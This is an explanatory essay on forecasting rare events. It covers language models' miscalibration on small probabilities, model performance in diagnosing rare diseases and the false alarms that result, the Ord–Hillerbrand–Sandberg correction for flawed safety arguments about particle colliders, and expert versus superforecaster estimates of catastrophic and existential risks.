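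The training reward could also play a part. The Brier score is bounded and barely distinguishes between small probabilities, so a model trained on it has very little incentive to learn the difference between 0.1% and 5%. Lee and colleagues also told the models in the city prompts that the Brier score would decide their results, although they then scored the rare events in excess bits. The Brier score might explain a forecast of 5%, but it is a poor explanation for 30%, because forecasting 30% for an event with a true probability of 1.5% has an excess Brier loss of 0.08, which is more than forecasting 75% for a fair coin.

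Some evidence suggests that training after the initial stage makes the extrapolation problem worse. Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, each before and after it was trained to follow instructions. On epidemics that reversed, instruction training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It made no such difference for steady linear growth. Because instruction training combines many changes, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a bounded reward. It also provides no direct evidence about yes-or-no questions.

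Models might also not know how the simulated city works. To check this, Lee and colleagues gave them 206 true or false statements about the game's rules, with a penalty for wrong answers. Models with higher scores also forecast better, but some models are more capable in general. After an adjustment for this, knowledge of the game still correlated at 0.59 with accuracy on mid-range questions but only at 0.12 with accuracy on rare ones. Knowing more about earthquakes in the game did not obviously help models assign them a low enough probability. With only 24 models, this is suggestive at best, and the test rewarded models for admitting ignorance as well as for knowledge.

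Another possibility is that models treat being asked about an event as evidence that it might happen. People seldom ask about events that have no chance of happening, and forecasting tournaments tend to choose questions whose answers are uncertain. A model that has learned this pattern may raise its estimate of a meltdown because somebody asked about it. That would fit the high forecasts for single questions, but Lee and colleagues did not test it, and the lack of other events to compare would explain those forecasts equally well.

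### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to supply the base rate. GPT-4 was almost always right about the invented disease, but that was a textbook problem in which the question stated the disease's frequency and no other number mattered. In the city simulator, the models never saw how often each event had happened in other cities. Adding those frequencies to the report would be a good test of this remedy, because predicting from the base rate alone scored better than eight of the models.

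Describing the data in words has had mixed results. When Merrill and colleagues told the models which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting, the correlation between capability and quality rose from −0.49 to +0.39. For measles, adding one sentence identifying the numbers as data on a communicable disease moved the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. For hyperinflation, naming the data made no difference, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions. A general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" failed for COVID-19 and hyperinflation and helped only partly for house prices. Reminding a model that growth can stop therefore does not reliably fix the problem, even when the model can identify the relevant history.

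Asking a model for odds, such as "1 in 500", would make very small probabilities easier to write and make it natural to adjust an estimate by a ratio, such as halving it. It could also make large errors more likely, since 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000 look alike on the page. None of the experiments described here tried this format.

Recalibration leaves the model alone and corrects its answers afterwards. A common method fits two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to past forecasts and outcomes:

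$$\log\frac{f'}{1-f'} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{f}{1-f}$$

If events to which a model gives a 10% probability happen 1.5% of the time, dividing its odds by 7.3 (with $\beta$ equal to 1) corrects these forecasts. Applying the same correction to the mid-range questions in the strategy game would lower an average forecast of 31% to about 6%, when the true average was 50%. A correction fitted to single questions would also overcorrect forecasts for batches of 50. Recalibration can work only if the model, the prompt and the kind of event stay about the same, and fitting it for events near 1 in 1,000 takes an enormous number of past cases.

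A more thorough version trains a separate statistical model on the language model's internal values. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* reports a test of this on the same 660 patients. For heart failure, Llama's average calibration error fell from 77 points to 7, and the new estimates also ranked patients better. However, the diseases were common in this group, and the method needs access to the model's internals, which companies do not usually provide for their best models.

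Training could also reward calibration. Scoring forecasts of rare events against real outcomes would nearly always reward the lowest estimate, because the event usually doesn't happen. Scoring them against how often the event occurs across replays avoids this. Lee and colleagues suggest training models this way but have not yet tested whether the improvement would carry over to real forecasts. Their results give some reason for doubt, since models that did well on rare events in the simulated city did not reliably do so in the strategy game.

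## Rare diagnoses, missed and over-suspected

A model can err by missing a rare disease in a patient who has it or by suspecting it in a patient who does not. A man with chest pain could die if the model misses an aortic dissection. If he has only heartburn, warning him to get his aorta scanned means a frightening night, a dose of radiation and a bill, and the scan may turn up something harmless that leads to more tests. Doctors call a rare diagnosis a zebra, from the advice to think of horses, not zebras, when you hear hoofbeats.

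Reducing missed diagnoses often increases false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose a model scores every patient and mentions dissection whenever the score passes a cutoff. Among 9,800 patients with chest pain, about 10 have a dissection. A high cutoff might flag 5 of those 10 along with 100 other patients, while a lower one might flag 9 of the 10 along with 1,000 others. Telling a model to "consider rare causes" probably has much the same effect as lowering the cutoff. The model can reduce both errors at once only by getting better at distinguishing patients who have a dissection from those who don't, which takes new information about the patient or better use of the information it already has.

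### Improbable one by one, common together

Each rare disease is improbable, but there are more than 7,000 of them. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of Americans with a rare disease at 1 in 10, while *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 3.5–5.9% of the population. Even at 1 in 10, the average rare disease would affect only about 1 person in 70,000. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (Schumacher, Naik and Kannan, 2025) reports that about 100 of these diseases account for 80% of diagnoses, so the rest would each affect about 1 person in 350,000 on average.

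These figures measure how many people have a rare disease, not the chance that a rare disease explains a new symptom, since someone with a rare clotting disorder still gets colds. The share is higher in hospitals. Eiz AlDin and colleagues sampled 1,000 patients from an American hospital database and confirmed from the notes that 145 had a rare disease, though some of those diseases may have been largely unrelated to the admission.

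When many rare diseases fit the same symptoms, their probabilities add up. If 300 diseases each have a chance of 1 in 2,000, and the patient has at most one of them, the chance that he has one is 15%. A doctor could correctly call each disease very unlikely and still be wrong to rule out a rare cause.

Doctors tend to give too little weight to diagnoses that nobody has listed. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to doctors at Stanford and asked how likely each diagnosis was. One group's list contained gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other group's list also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" on the short list covers the same diseases as the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" on the long list, so the two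 totals should be equal. On average, the first group's total was 50% and the second group's was 69%.

In another of their experiments, doctors in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, leave but die within a year, live for one to ten years, or live for more than ten. Exactly one of these has to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%.

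The two experiments suggest that missed and over-suspected diagnoses can have the same source, because people give too little probability to a disease nobody names and too much to one they are asked about on its own. Language models may do something similar, since they overestimated rare events in the simulated city more when a prompt asked about only one. A chatbot that lists five diagnoses without giving a probability for "something else" can also lead readers to forget the other possibilities.

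### How often models miss them

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, measured how models' diagnostic accuracy changes as diseases get rarer. They used 2,000 records of real patients with confirmed diagnoses, mostly genetic. Each record listed the patient's findings in standard terms, such as seizures or short stature, and each model had to rank five possible diseases and give its confidence in each. Jiang and colleagues classed the diseases of 939 patients as ultra-rare, meaning that each affects fewer than 1 person in 100,000.

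| System | Right disease ranked first, less rare | Right disease ranked first, ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7–41% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five models trained for medicine | 36–47% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Program that matches findings to disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

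DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning returned answers for only 849 of the 939 patients, and the cases without answers were harder, so the raw comparison overstates the gain from reasoning. Among patients with answers from both settings, the gain was 1.9 points.

A few well-known diseases also exaggerate the drop in accuracy. In the full collection from which the 2,000 records came, neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for more than a third of the less rare cases. The small models' accuracy falls by a factor of 9 to 25 between the two groups when every patient counts equally, but by a factor of 2 to 6 when every disease does. Their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases stays below 5% either way.

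A model can reason well and still score low on such a test. If a disease affects 1 person in a million, and the patient's findings are 1,000 times more probable with it than without it, its probability is still only about 0.1%. A model is therefore right to rank a more common disease first, but its answer is marked wrong because this patient has the rare one. The matching program in the table compares the patient's findings with published profiles without considering how common each disease is. This helps on a test full of ultra-rare diseases but would be a serious fault in a clinic. The program's score may also be inflated, because one curator's account created nearly all the patient records and many of the profiles. Under the strictest control for this overlap, its accuracy fell from 25.6% to 5.2%.

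Proper weighting of base rates probably explains little of the small models' failure, though. A model with enough information about the rare disease could rank a more likely, common one first and still list the rare one second or third. But the small models' lists of five included the right disease in only 2–8% of ultra-rare cases.

In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) gave four Chinese models 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. With only the initial information, the models' first diagnosis was right in 82–89% of the COPD cases and 7–36% of the polychondritis cases. When the models also had examination findings and test results, the best one diagnosed 79% of the polychondritis cases correctly.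 Raters identified 61 errors in the wrong final answers about polychondritis and attributed only 9 to favouring common diseases despite recognized clues. The most common error (21 instances) was ignoring negative findings, such as a normal test result.

Real hospital notes are harder to use than tidy summaries because they contain so much irrelevant information. Eiz AlDin and colleagues extracted an average of 128 findings for each of the 145 patients in MIMIC-RD and asked five open models for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the correct disease first for 20% of the 192 diagnoses and included it in its top ten for 40%. The task was easier than a doctor's in one respect, because the models only had to consider rare diseases.

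### The selective-accuracy ceiling

A model that is usually wrong could still be useful if it answered only when confident and left the other patients to a specialist. Its accuracy on the cases it answers is called selective accuracy, and Jiang and colleagues use a simple count to show how low this can be.

Suppose a model's first diagnosis is right for 46 of 1,000 patients, or 4.6%, and it answers only for the 100 patients about whom it is most confident. Even if all 46 correct diagnoses are among those 100, the other 54 are wrong. Selective accuracy therefore can't exceed 46%, however good the confidence score is. If $p$ is the share of all cases that the model gets right and $c$ is the share it answers, then

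$$\text{selective accuracy} \le \min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right)$$

To be right on at least half of the 10% of cases it answers, a model must diagnose at least 5% of all cases correctly, and none of the eight small models did. Recalibration cannot help, because it changes a model's confidence in its diagnoses but not the diagnoses themselves. The remedies are to use a more accurate model, answer fewer cases, or set an easier target. For example, if the right disease only has to appear in a list of five, Llama 3.1 8B is right on 8.4% of all cases instead of 4.6%, and the highest accuracy it could reach on 10% of cases rises from 46% to 84%.

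The models that Jiang and colleagues report on in detail fell short of even these low ceilings. Qwen2.5-14B's most confident answers covered 16% of the ultra-rare cases, and 18% of those answers were right, compared with an accuracy ceiling of about 26% at that coverage. Llama 3.1 8B stated the same confidence so often that its most confident group covered 92% of the cases, which made its confidence almost useless for choosing which diagnoses to trust.

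DeepSeek's models were right on at least 15.8% of cases, so a perfect ranking by confidence would have made them right on all of their most confident 10%. Their actual accuracy on that tenth was about 69–79%, but only if ties between equally confident answers are broken in their favour. With random tie-breaking, only one of the three settings reached 50%.

### Confident and wrong

Jiang and colleagues describe the models as badly overconfident about ultra-rare diseases. They report the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the gap was 42 percentage points on less rare diseases, where its accuracy was about 41%, and 73 points on ultra-rare ones, where its accuracy was about 4%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, adding the gap to the accuracy gives its average stated confidence, roughly 83% for the less rare diseases and 77% for the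 ultra-rare ones. Its confidence was therefore only slightly lower on ultra-rare diseases, although its accuracy was lower by a factor of nine. These confidence estimates are approximate, partly because the gap was calculated using a slightly different rule for what counts as a correct answer.

The same model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time, while two of the smallest models were close to chance. This is little help to a user who sees a single answer marked "80%", because the number is far too high and the user has nothing to compare it with.

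A model's help can also make doctors overconfident. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 76 doctors each diagnosed five cases. All could search the internet, and half could also use RaDaR, a model trained for rare diseases. Doctors with RaDaR were right in 49% of cases, compared with 28% for the others. But when they were wrong, doctors with RaDaR reported high confidence 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. Confident wrong diagnoses therefore made up about a third of all answers with RaDaR and about a fifth without it. The trial used only rare-disease cases, so it could not measure how often RaDaR would lead a doctor to suspect a rare disease in a patient with a common one.

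### Leaving the probabilities to a separate program

A Bayesian program can keep track of the base rates that a language model might neglect. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the language model only translates what the patient says into findings and puts the next question into words. A separate program starts with a prior for each disease and applies Bayes' rule after every answer. It chooses the question with the highest expected information, and it gives a diagnosis only if one disease's probability passes a threshold. Kesmen and colleagues report that cheap language models combined with this program diagnosed simulated patients more accurately than larger models working alone.

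A clinic can inspect the priors and replace them with its own figures without retraining anything. But the main test covered only 49 diseases, and the program divides all the probability among the diseases on its list. Any other disease has a prior of zero, which no symptom can raise. This is an extreme version of the mistake that Redelmeier and colleagues found in doctors. Adding an entry for "none of these" would help, although somebody would have to estimate how common each symptom is in patients with an unlisted disease.

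The source of the priors also matters. In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a simple Bayesian program from the text used to train a small language model. Its prior for a disease is how often the name appears in that text, and it measures the evidence by counting how often the disease and each symptom appear near each other. On 719 exam questions with five options, the program scored 46.7% and the language model scored 44.1%. The program matched this older model without using data on how many people have each disease. How often people write about a disease can be very different from how many people get it, particularly if the disease is rare but famous.

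The program and the language model were right on largely different questions, so the model was probably not just counting words. Still, exam results are weak evidence that a model has the right base rates for patients. Jia and colleagues also cite research in which DXplain, a diagnostic program dating from the 1980s, did better than language models on unpublished cases.

### RareScale and the balance between common and rare

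Schumacher and colleagues tried to miss fewer rare diseases without adding them to every list of possible diagnoses. Their system, RareScale, starts from an older diagnostic program in which medical experts recorded how strongly each symptom suggests each disease and how often the symptom occurs in patients with that disease. They used this program to simulate patients with 575 rare diseases, and had language models turn the cases into conversations between a patient and a clinician. They then trained a small model to propose up to five rare diseases for each conversation. A larger model, such as GPT-4o, first lists five diagnoses, then chooses a final five from its list and the rare candidates, and may reject all of the rare ones.

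In conversations written by GPT-4o, the share of final lists that included the right disease rose from 57% to 74% with the rare candidates. The share with the right disease in first place rose only from 29% to 33%. That may be a good result, because a rare disease often belongs in third or fourth place, where a doctor will see it but still check the common causes first.

When GPT-4o generated the rare candidates itself, the share of lists with the right disease fell to 53%, so simply listing more rare diseases would not explain the improvement. The small model must have supplied knowledge that GPT-4o lacked or did not use. The test may have been easier than real practice, though, because Schumacher and colleagues kept only simulated patients for whom the diagnostic program ranked the intended disease first.

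Schumacher and colleagues did not test the balance between common and rare diseases, since every simulated patient had a rare one. They write that the small model alone "would likely overproduce rare diagnoses", and they rely on the larger model to reject the bad candidates. It is unknown whether the larger model does so for a patient with flu. The final list has only five places, so every unnecessary rare disease would push out a more likely one. Running RareScale on a thousand ordinary conversations would show how often this happens.

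One of their suggestions is to use such a system only after doctors have ruled out or treated the common causes. Pulmonary legionellosis, a rare lung infection, looks much like flu or ordinary pneumonia, so a doctor would treat those first. If the treatment fails, the common diseases become less likely and each rare one becomes more likely. But the delay could be fatal for a patient with a dissection.

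### What the 80% failure rate counts

A study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026 seems to show that models do badly at listing possible diagnoses. The researchers gave 21 models 29 published cases in stages, starting with the patient's age, sex and symptoms, and medical students graded the answers. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information, but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms.

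The 80% failure rate probably counts every list of possible diagnoses that is not completely correct, so it does not mean that models missed the patient's disease 80% of the time. The hospital's announcement does not define a failure, but its other figures suggest this strict standard. The researchers also gave each model an overall score, ranging from 64% to 78%, for listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, making the final diagnosis and managing treatment. The scoring method penalizes uneven performance, and a model with 20% on the first task and perfect marks on the other three would average only 80% even before any penalty. The overall score therefore probably includes partial credit for a partly correct list.

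Under an all-or-nothing rule, a fairly good model can fail most of the time. If it has to judge five candidate diseases and gets each one right 70% of the time, independently, it will get at least one wrong 83% of the time. A list could also fail either because it omits a dangerous rare disease or because it includes one that doesn't belong, and you can't tell from the failure rate alone which error is more common.

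### Evidence of false alarms

RareLens provides the most direct evidence on over-suspicion, because Chen and colleagues included patients without rare diseases. One part of their system estimates the risk that a patient has any rare disease, using only what a doctor would know at a first visit. On 31,505 test cases, it flagged 77.8% of patients with a rare disease and 6.5% of the others. Of the patients it flagged, 82% had a rare disease.

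The 82% depends on the mix of patients, because 27% of the test cases had a rare disease. A flag multiplies the odds by 77.8 ÷ 6.5, or about 12, so it means much less in a group where rare diseases are less common. If the same error rates applied elsewhere, 10,000 patients would produce these results:

| Patients with a rare disease | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed | Share of flags that are correct |
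|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (the test) | 2,116 | 473 | 604 | 82% |
| 10% | 778 | 585 | 222 | 57% |
| 5% | 389 | 618 | 111 | 39% |
| 1% | 78 | 644 | 22 | 11% |

It is uncertain which row applies to primary care, because that depends on the share of patients who have an undiagnosed rare disease. This is lower than the share of the population with a rare disease, since many of those people already have a diagnosis. If it were 1%, there would be about eight false alarms for every correct flag.

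A change in the mix affects stated probabilities too. If a model's probabilities are calibrated for one group and the likelihood ratios stay the same, the correct odds in another group are

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{prior odds in the new group}}{\text{prior odds in the old group}}$$

Lowering the prevalence from 27% in the test mix to 1% in the clinic divides the odds by about 37. A risk of 50%, calibrated on the test mix, would become 2.6% in the clinic, and a risk of 80% would become about 10%. Chen and colleagues call their risk estimates calibrated, but a clinic that used them without this correction would frighten many people needlessly.

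The error rates may not carry over to outside cases either. Chen and colleagues also tested the system against 23 doctors on 1,287 outside cases, of which 371 were rare diseases. The system detected 78% of the rare cases, and doctors working alone detected 37%. Overall accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 82.9% across the system, the unaided doctors and the doctors with the system's help. Even if the system had the highest accuracy in that range, it must have raised false alarms for at least 15% of the patients without a rare disease, more than twice the rate in the first test. Even if the unaided doctors had the lowest, they did so for at most 8%. The system therefore over-suspected rare diseases about twice as often as the doctors did, or more.

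When doctors could see the system's output, they detected 57% of the rare cases, and their false alarm rate hardly changed. This is good evidence that a model can reduce missed diagnoses without increasing false alarms, at least when a doctor makes the final decision. But the cases came from past records, and Chen and colleagues say that only a prospective study can show whether referrals would improve.

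Wang and colleagues' COPD cases are weak evidence against extreme over-suspicion. Each of the four models got the first diagnosis wrong in only 3 to 5 of the 28 cases, so none can have put a rare disease first in more than 18% of them. But Wang and colleagues chose cases with a clear diagnosis and no other major illness, which should make models less likely to suggest a rare disease. They also scored only whether COPD was on the list, so a model could have been marked correct even if it also suggested three rare diseases.

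None of these results include a count of unnecessary tests. That number depends on what patients and doctors do after reading an answer, and doctors already tend to overestimate the probability of disease. A warning about a rare cause might lead to little extra testing if a doctor would have ordered a scan anyway, but to much more if the patient would not otherwise have sought care.

### Why published cases hide over-suspicion

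The false-alarm rate is the share of patients without a rare disease whom a model flags as having one. It can't be calculated on a benchmark built from rare-disease case reports, because every patient in the benchmark has a rare disease. As in any test that leaves out the non-events, a model loses no points for exaggerating the chance of a rare disease. Developers who use such a benchmark to choose between two models with equal medical knowledge will tend to prefer the one that flags rare diseases more often.

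Adding ordinary patients solves this only if they resemble the rare ones in every other way. Chen and colleagues collected their cases from published reports and hospital records. If most of the rare diseases came from the reports and most of the common ones from the records, a model could partly separate them by how the cases were written. They put all the cases into a standard format, which should have reduced this problem, but a remaining difference in writing could be one reason the false-alarm rate was so much higher on the outside cases.

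Case reports also make rare diseases easier to identify. The doctors who write them already know the diagnosis, so they mention the findings that point to it and leave out much of the rest. To imitate a less complete examination, Jiang and colleagues removed the most informative 30% of each patient's findings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning off, then ranked the right disease first in only 5.6% of ultra-rare cases, down from 18.6%. The test was deliberately harsher than a real incomplete examination, in which a doctor would miss some uninformative findings too.

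The same bias affects claims about earlier diagnosis. The team that built RaDaR ran it on the records of 113 patients who were eventually diagnosed with a rare disease. For 61% of them, RaDaR listed the disease at a visit before the one when doctors first suspected it. But it listed up to ten diseases per visit, and patients averaged about 4.5 visits before a doctor suspected the right disease. That is up to about 45 entries per patient on average, counting repeats, and at most one of the diseases listed was the final diagnosis. For patients without a rare disease, every entry would be wrong, but the study included no such patients.

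### A test at realistic prevalence

A better test would start with consecutive patients at ordinary clinics and give the model only what they reported at the first visit, preferably in their own words. Suppose 20,000 patients take part and 1% of them, or 200, have an undiagnosed rare disease that explains their symptoms. With the error rates of the first RareLens test, a model would correctly flag 156 of the 200, miss 44, and falsely flag about 1,290 other patients.

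Counting the misses would be the hard part. The 44 missed patients would be among more than 18,500 whom the model had not flagged, and a careful review of 1,000 randomly chosen patients from that group would find only two or three on average. Researchers would have to follow everyone's medical records, probably for years, since patients with rare diseases often wait four to six years for a diagnosis. With a shorter follow-up, some correct suspicions would also look like false alarms.

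Even 20,000 patients would be far too few to check the probability of each disease, because a disease that affects 1 person in 100,000 would probably not appear among them. But they would be enough to check totals. If the model gave a probability for every disease it named and another for "something not on this list", researchers could compare the sum of its probabilities for rare diseases with the number of patients who turned out to have one. They could also count how often the right diagnosis was missing from the list.

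Researchers should randomly choose some patients to see the model's answer while the others get the usual care. The difference between the two groups in scans, referrals and emergency visits would measure the unnecessary tests directly. Researchers should also report misses and false alarms per 1,000 patients at several cutoffs, because a clinic without a scanner and a hospital with one may reasonably choose different cutoffs.

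## Catastrophic risks with little or no track record

A hospital can check the figure of 1 in 980 for aortic dissection by counting its own patients, but human extinction has never happened and can happen only once, so there is no record to check a forecast against. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction this century a probability of 1% and another gives it 0.001%. Their forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives to 2100, because otherwise nobody will be left to do it. Survival would favor the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01 (99.999% to 99%), which is almost no evidence about which of them was right.

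Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so it can apply to a forecast of a unique event only as part of a larger set. That set could include other forecasts by the same person, other arguments of the same kind, or smaller disasters that the same theory predicts. Choosing among them is another case of the reference class problem. A person's good record on elections is evidence of how reliable their forecast of nuclear war is only if both draw on the same skill.

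### When the argument might be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, treat a risk estimate as one of a large set of arguments, some of which contain mistakes. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Their first premise is that this figure is conditional: it is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. No argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

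$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

This follows from the axioms of probability, so the dispute has to be about the numbers. The second premise is that the chance of a flaw, $P(\neg A)$, is far greater than one in a billion. In a billion arguments that look watertight, there would be many hidden mistakes. The third is that the catastrophe is also more probable than one in a billion if the argument fails. For illustration, Ord and colleagues set both of these numbers at 1 in 1,000:

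$$P(X) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so refining the calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the total. If the catastrophe did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been flawed.

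Allowing for mistakes nearly always raises a tiny estimate, because the report's figure of one in a billion could be too high by at most one in a billion but too low by far more. The correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, since it might change 10% to 10.001%.

### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to physics experiments that some people feared would destroy the Earth. One fear was that a collider might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert every atomic nucleus it touched into more of itself. In 1999 a group of physicists argued that cosmic rays, natural high-energy particles, cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. From this they calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. The argument had around 30 steps. If each had a 1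 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety case. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

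Ord and colleagues rightly count this as evidence that safety arguments can fail. But the corrected bound was lower than the original, so the conclusion held even though the argument was flawed. This suggests that $P(X \mid \neg A)$ can also be very small.

Ord and colleagues used the formula to work out what would make the risk from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in Geneva acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 would require the second term, the chance that the safety argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such arguments were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the LHC safety report should not be the final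 word.

Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, had helped write the main analysis of the danger from black holes at the laboratory's LHC. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Replacing that number with zero in the formula would make no visible difference to the total. Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reports that Mangano objected to Ord's reasoning, saying he could apply the 1-in-1,000 estimate "to everything". Ord replied that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence. This explains when the correction is worth making, but the formula holds for any risk, and Mangano's underlying question was where the numbers come from.

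### Estimating the two missing numbers

Ord and colleagues estimated the chance of a flaw partly from retractions. Journals in one large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, and a statistical model suggested the rate would be 0.1–1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, and in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

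A better estimate might come from taking the argument apart. Ord and colleagues separate three ways to fail: the background theory may be inadequate ($T$ means that it is adequate), the model built on it may leave something out ($M$ means that it does not), or someone may have miscalculated ($C$ means that nobody did). If calculation errors are independent of the other two, then

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

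The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test relied on a bad model. They understood the theory but neglected the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons of energy instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

The published error rates range from 0.006% to 11% because they count different things, so anyone who uses the formula has to define "flawed" in the same way for both the chance that an argument is flawed and the chance of disaster if it is. Suppose that 10% of safety arguments contain a mistake, but only 1 mistake in 100 affects the conclusion. If disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance when the conclusion fails, the second term of the formula is one in a million. Multiplying 10% by 1 in 1,000 gives 1 in 10,000,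 which is a hundred times too high because most of the mistakes were harmless.

The chance of disaster given a flaw is harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be. We can treat it as the prior, since a reader whose only safety argument has failed returns to the estimate they held before seeing it. The argument is then evidence that updates this prior. If the collider is dangerous, a safety argument can look sound only because it has a flaw that nobody noticed. If this would happen 1 time in 1,000, an apparently sound argument lowers the odds of disaster by a factor of only about 1,000, however small the probability in its conclusion.

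With a prior of 1 in 1,000, a reader ends up at 1 in a million, as in the example. But a strangelet disaster requires several unproven hypotheses about exotic matter to all be true, so a physicist might start from 1 in 10 million and end up at 1 in 10 billion. Much of the disagreement over the LHC seems to be about this prior, which can't be derived from retraction rates or the safety calculations. A very low prior for strangelets also doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of, just as Turing's rule for the cipher didn't cover other theories.

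Further arguments can add evidence if they would still hold even if the first one failed. In Mangano's analysis of black holes, the first argument is that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, those made by cosmic rays should keep an electric charge and so stop inside the Earth, where any danger would already have shown itself. If that was wrong too, black holes that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Three independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, would all fail only one time in a billion. But arguments that share authors and much of their physics can fail together, as repeated medical tests can.

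Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that they are wrong and that one should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the combined estimate is still about one in 10 million. They don't think that their approach would forbid everything, even something like dropping a pencil, because *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. (Whether tiny chances of enormous harm should govern decisions at all, a problem known as Pascal's mugging, is a separate question.)

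### A tournament on human extinction

No physical theory exists for calculating the risks of nuclear war or artificial intelligence, so people rely on judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that these risks differ from other risks only in degree, since the engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials either. The most systematic attempt to collect such judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

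The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had made unusually accurate short-range forecasts in earlier research, and 80 experts, mostly on particular risks. Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, describes the four stages in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organizers next merged expert and superforecaster teams, and finally showed each team other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote out their reasons at every stage and could earn money for persuading people.

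The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. These are the median forecasts for 2100, from the interview and from a summary of the results on AI by Hadshar and the institute:

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
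| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

The experts and superforecasters agreed on the risk from natural causes, for which geological and astronomical records provide a base rate. This counts against the idea that the experts exaggerate every small probability. The gap was widest for extinction from AI by 2030, which the experts put at 0.02% and the superforecasters at 0.0001%, a 200-fold difference. All of these forecasts were made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they are a poor guide to what the same people believe now.

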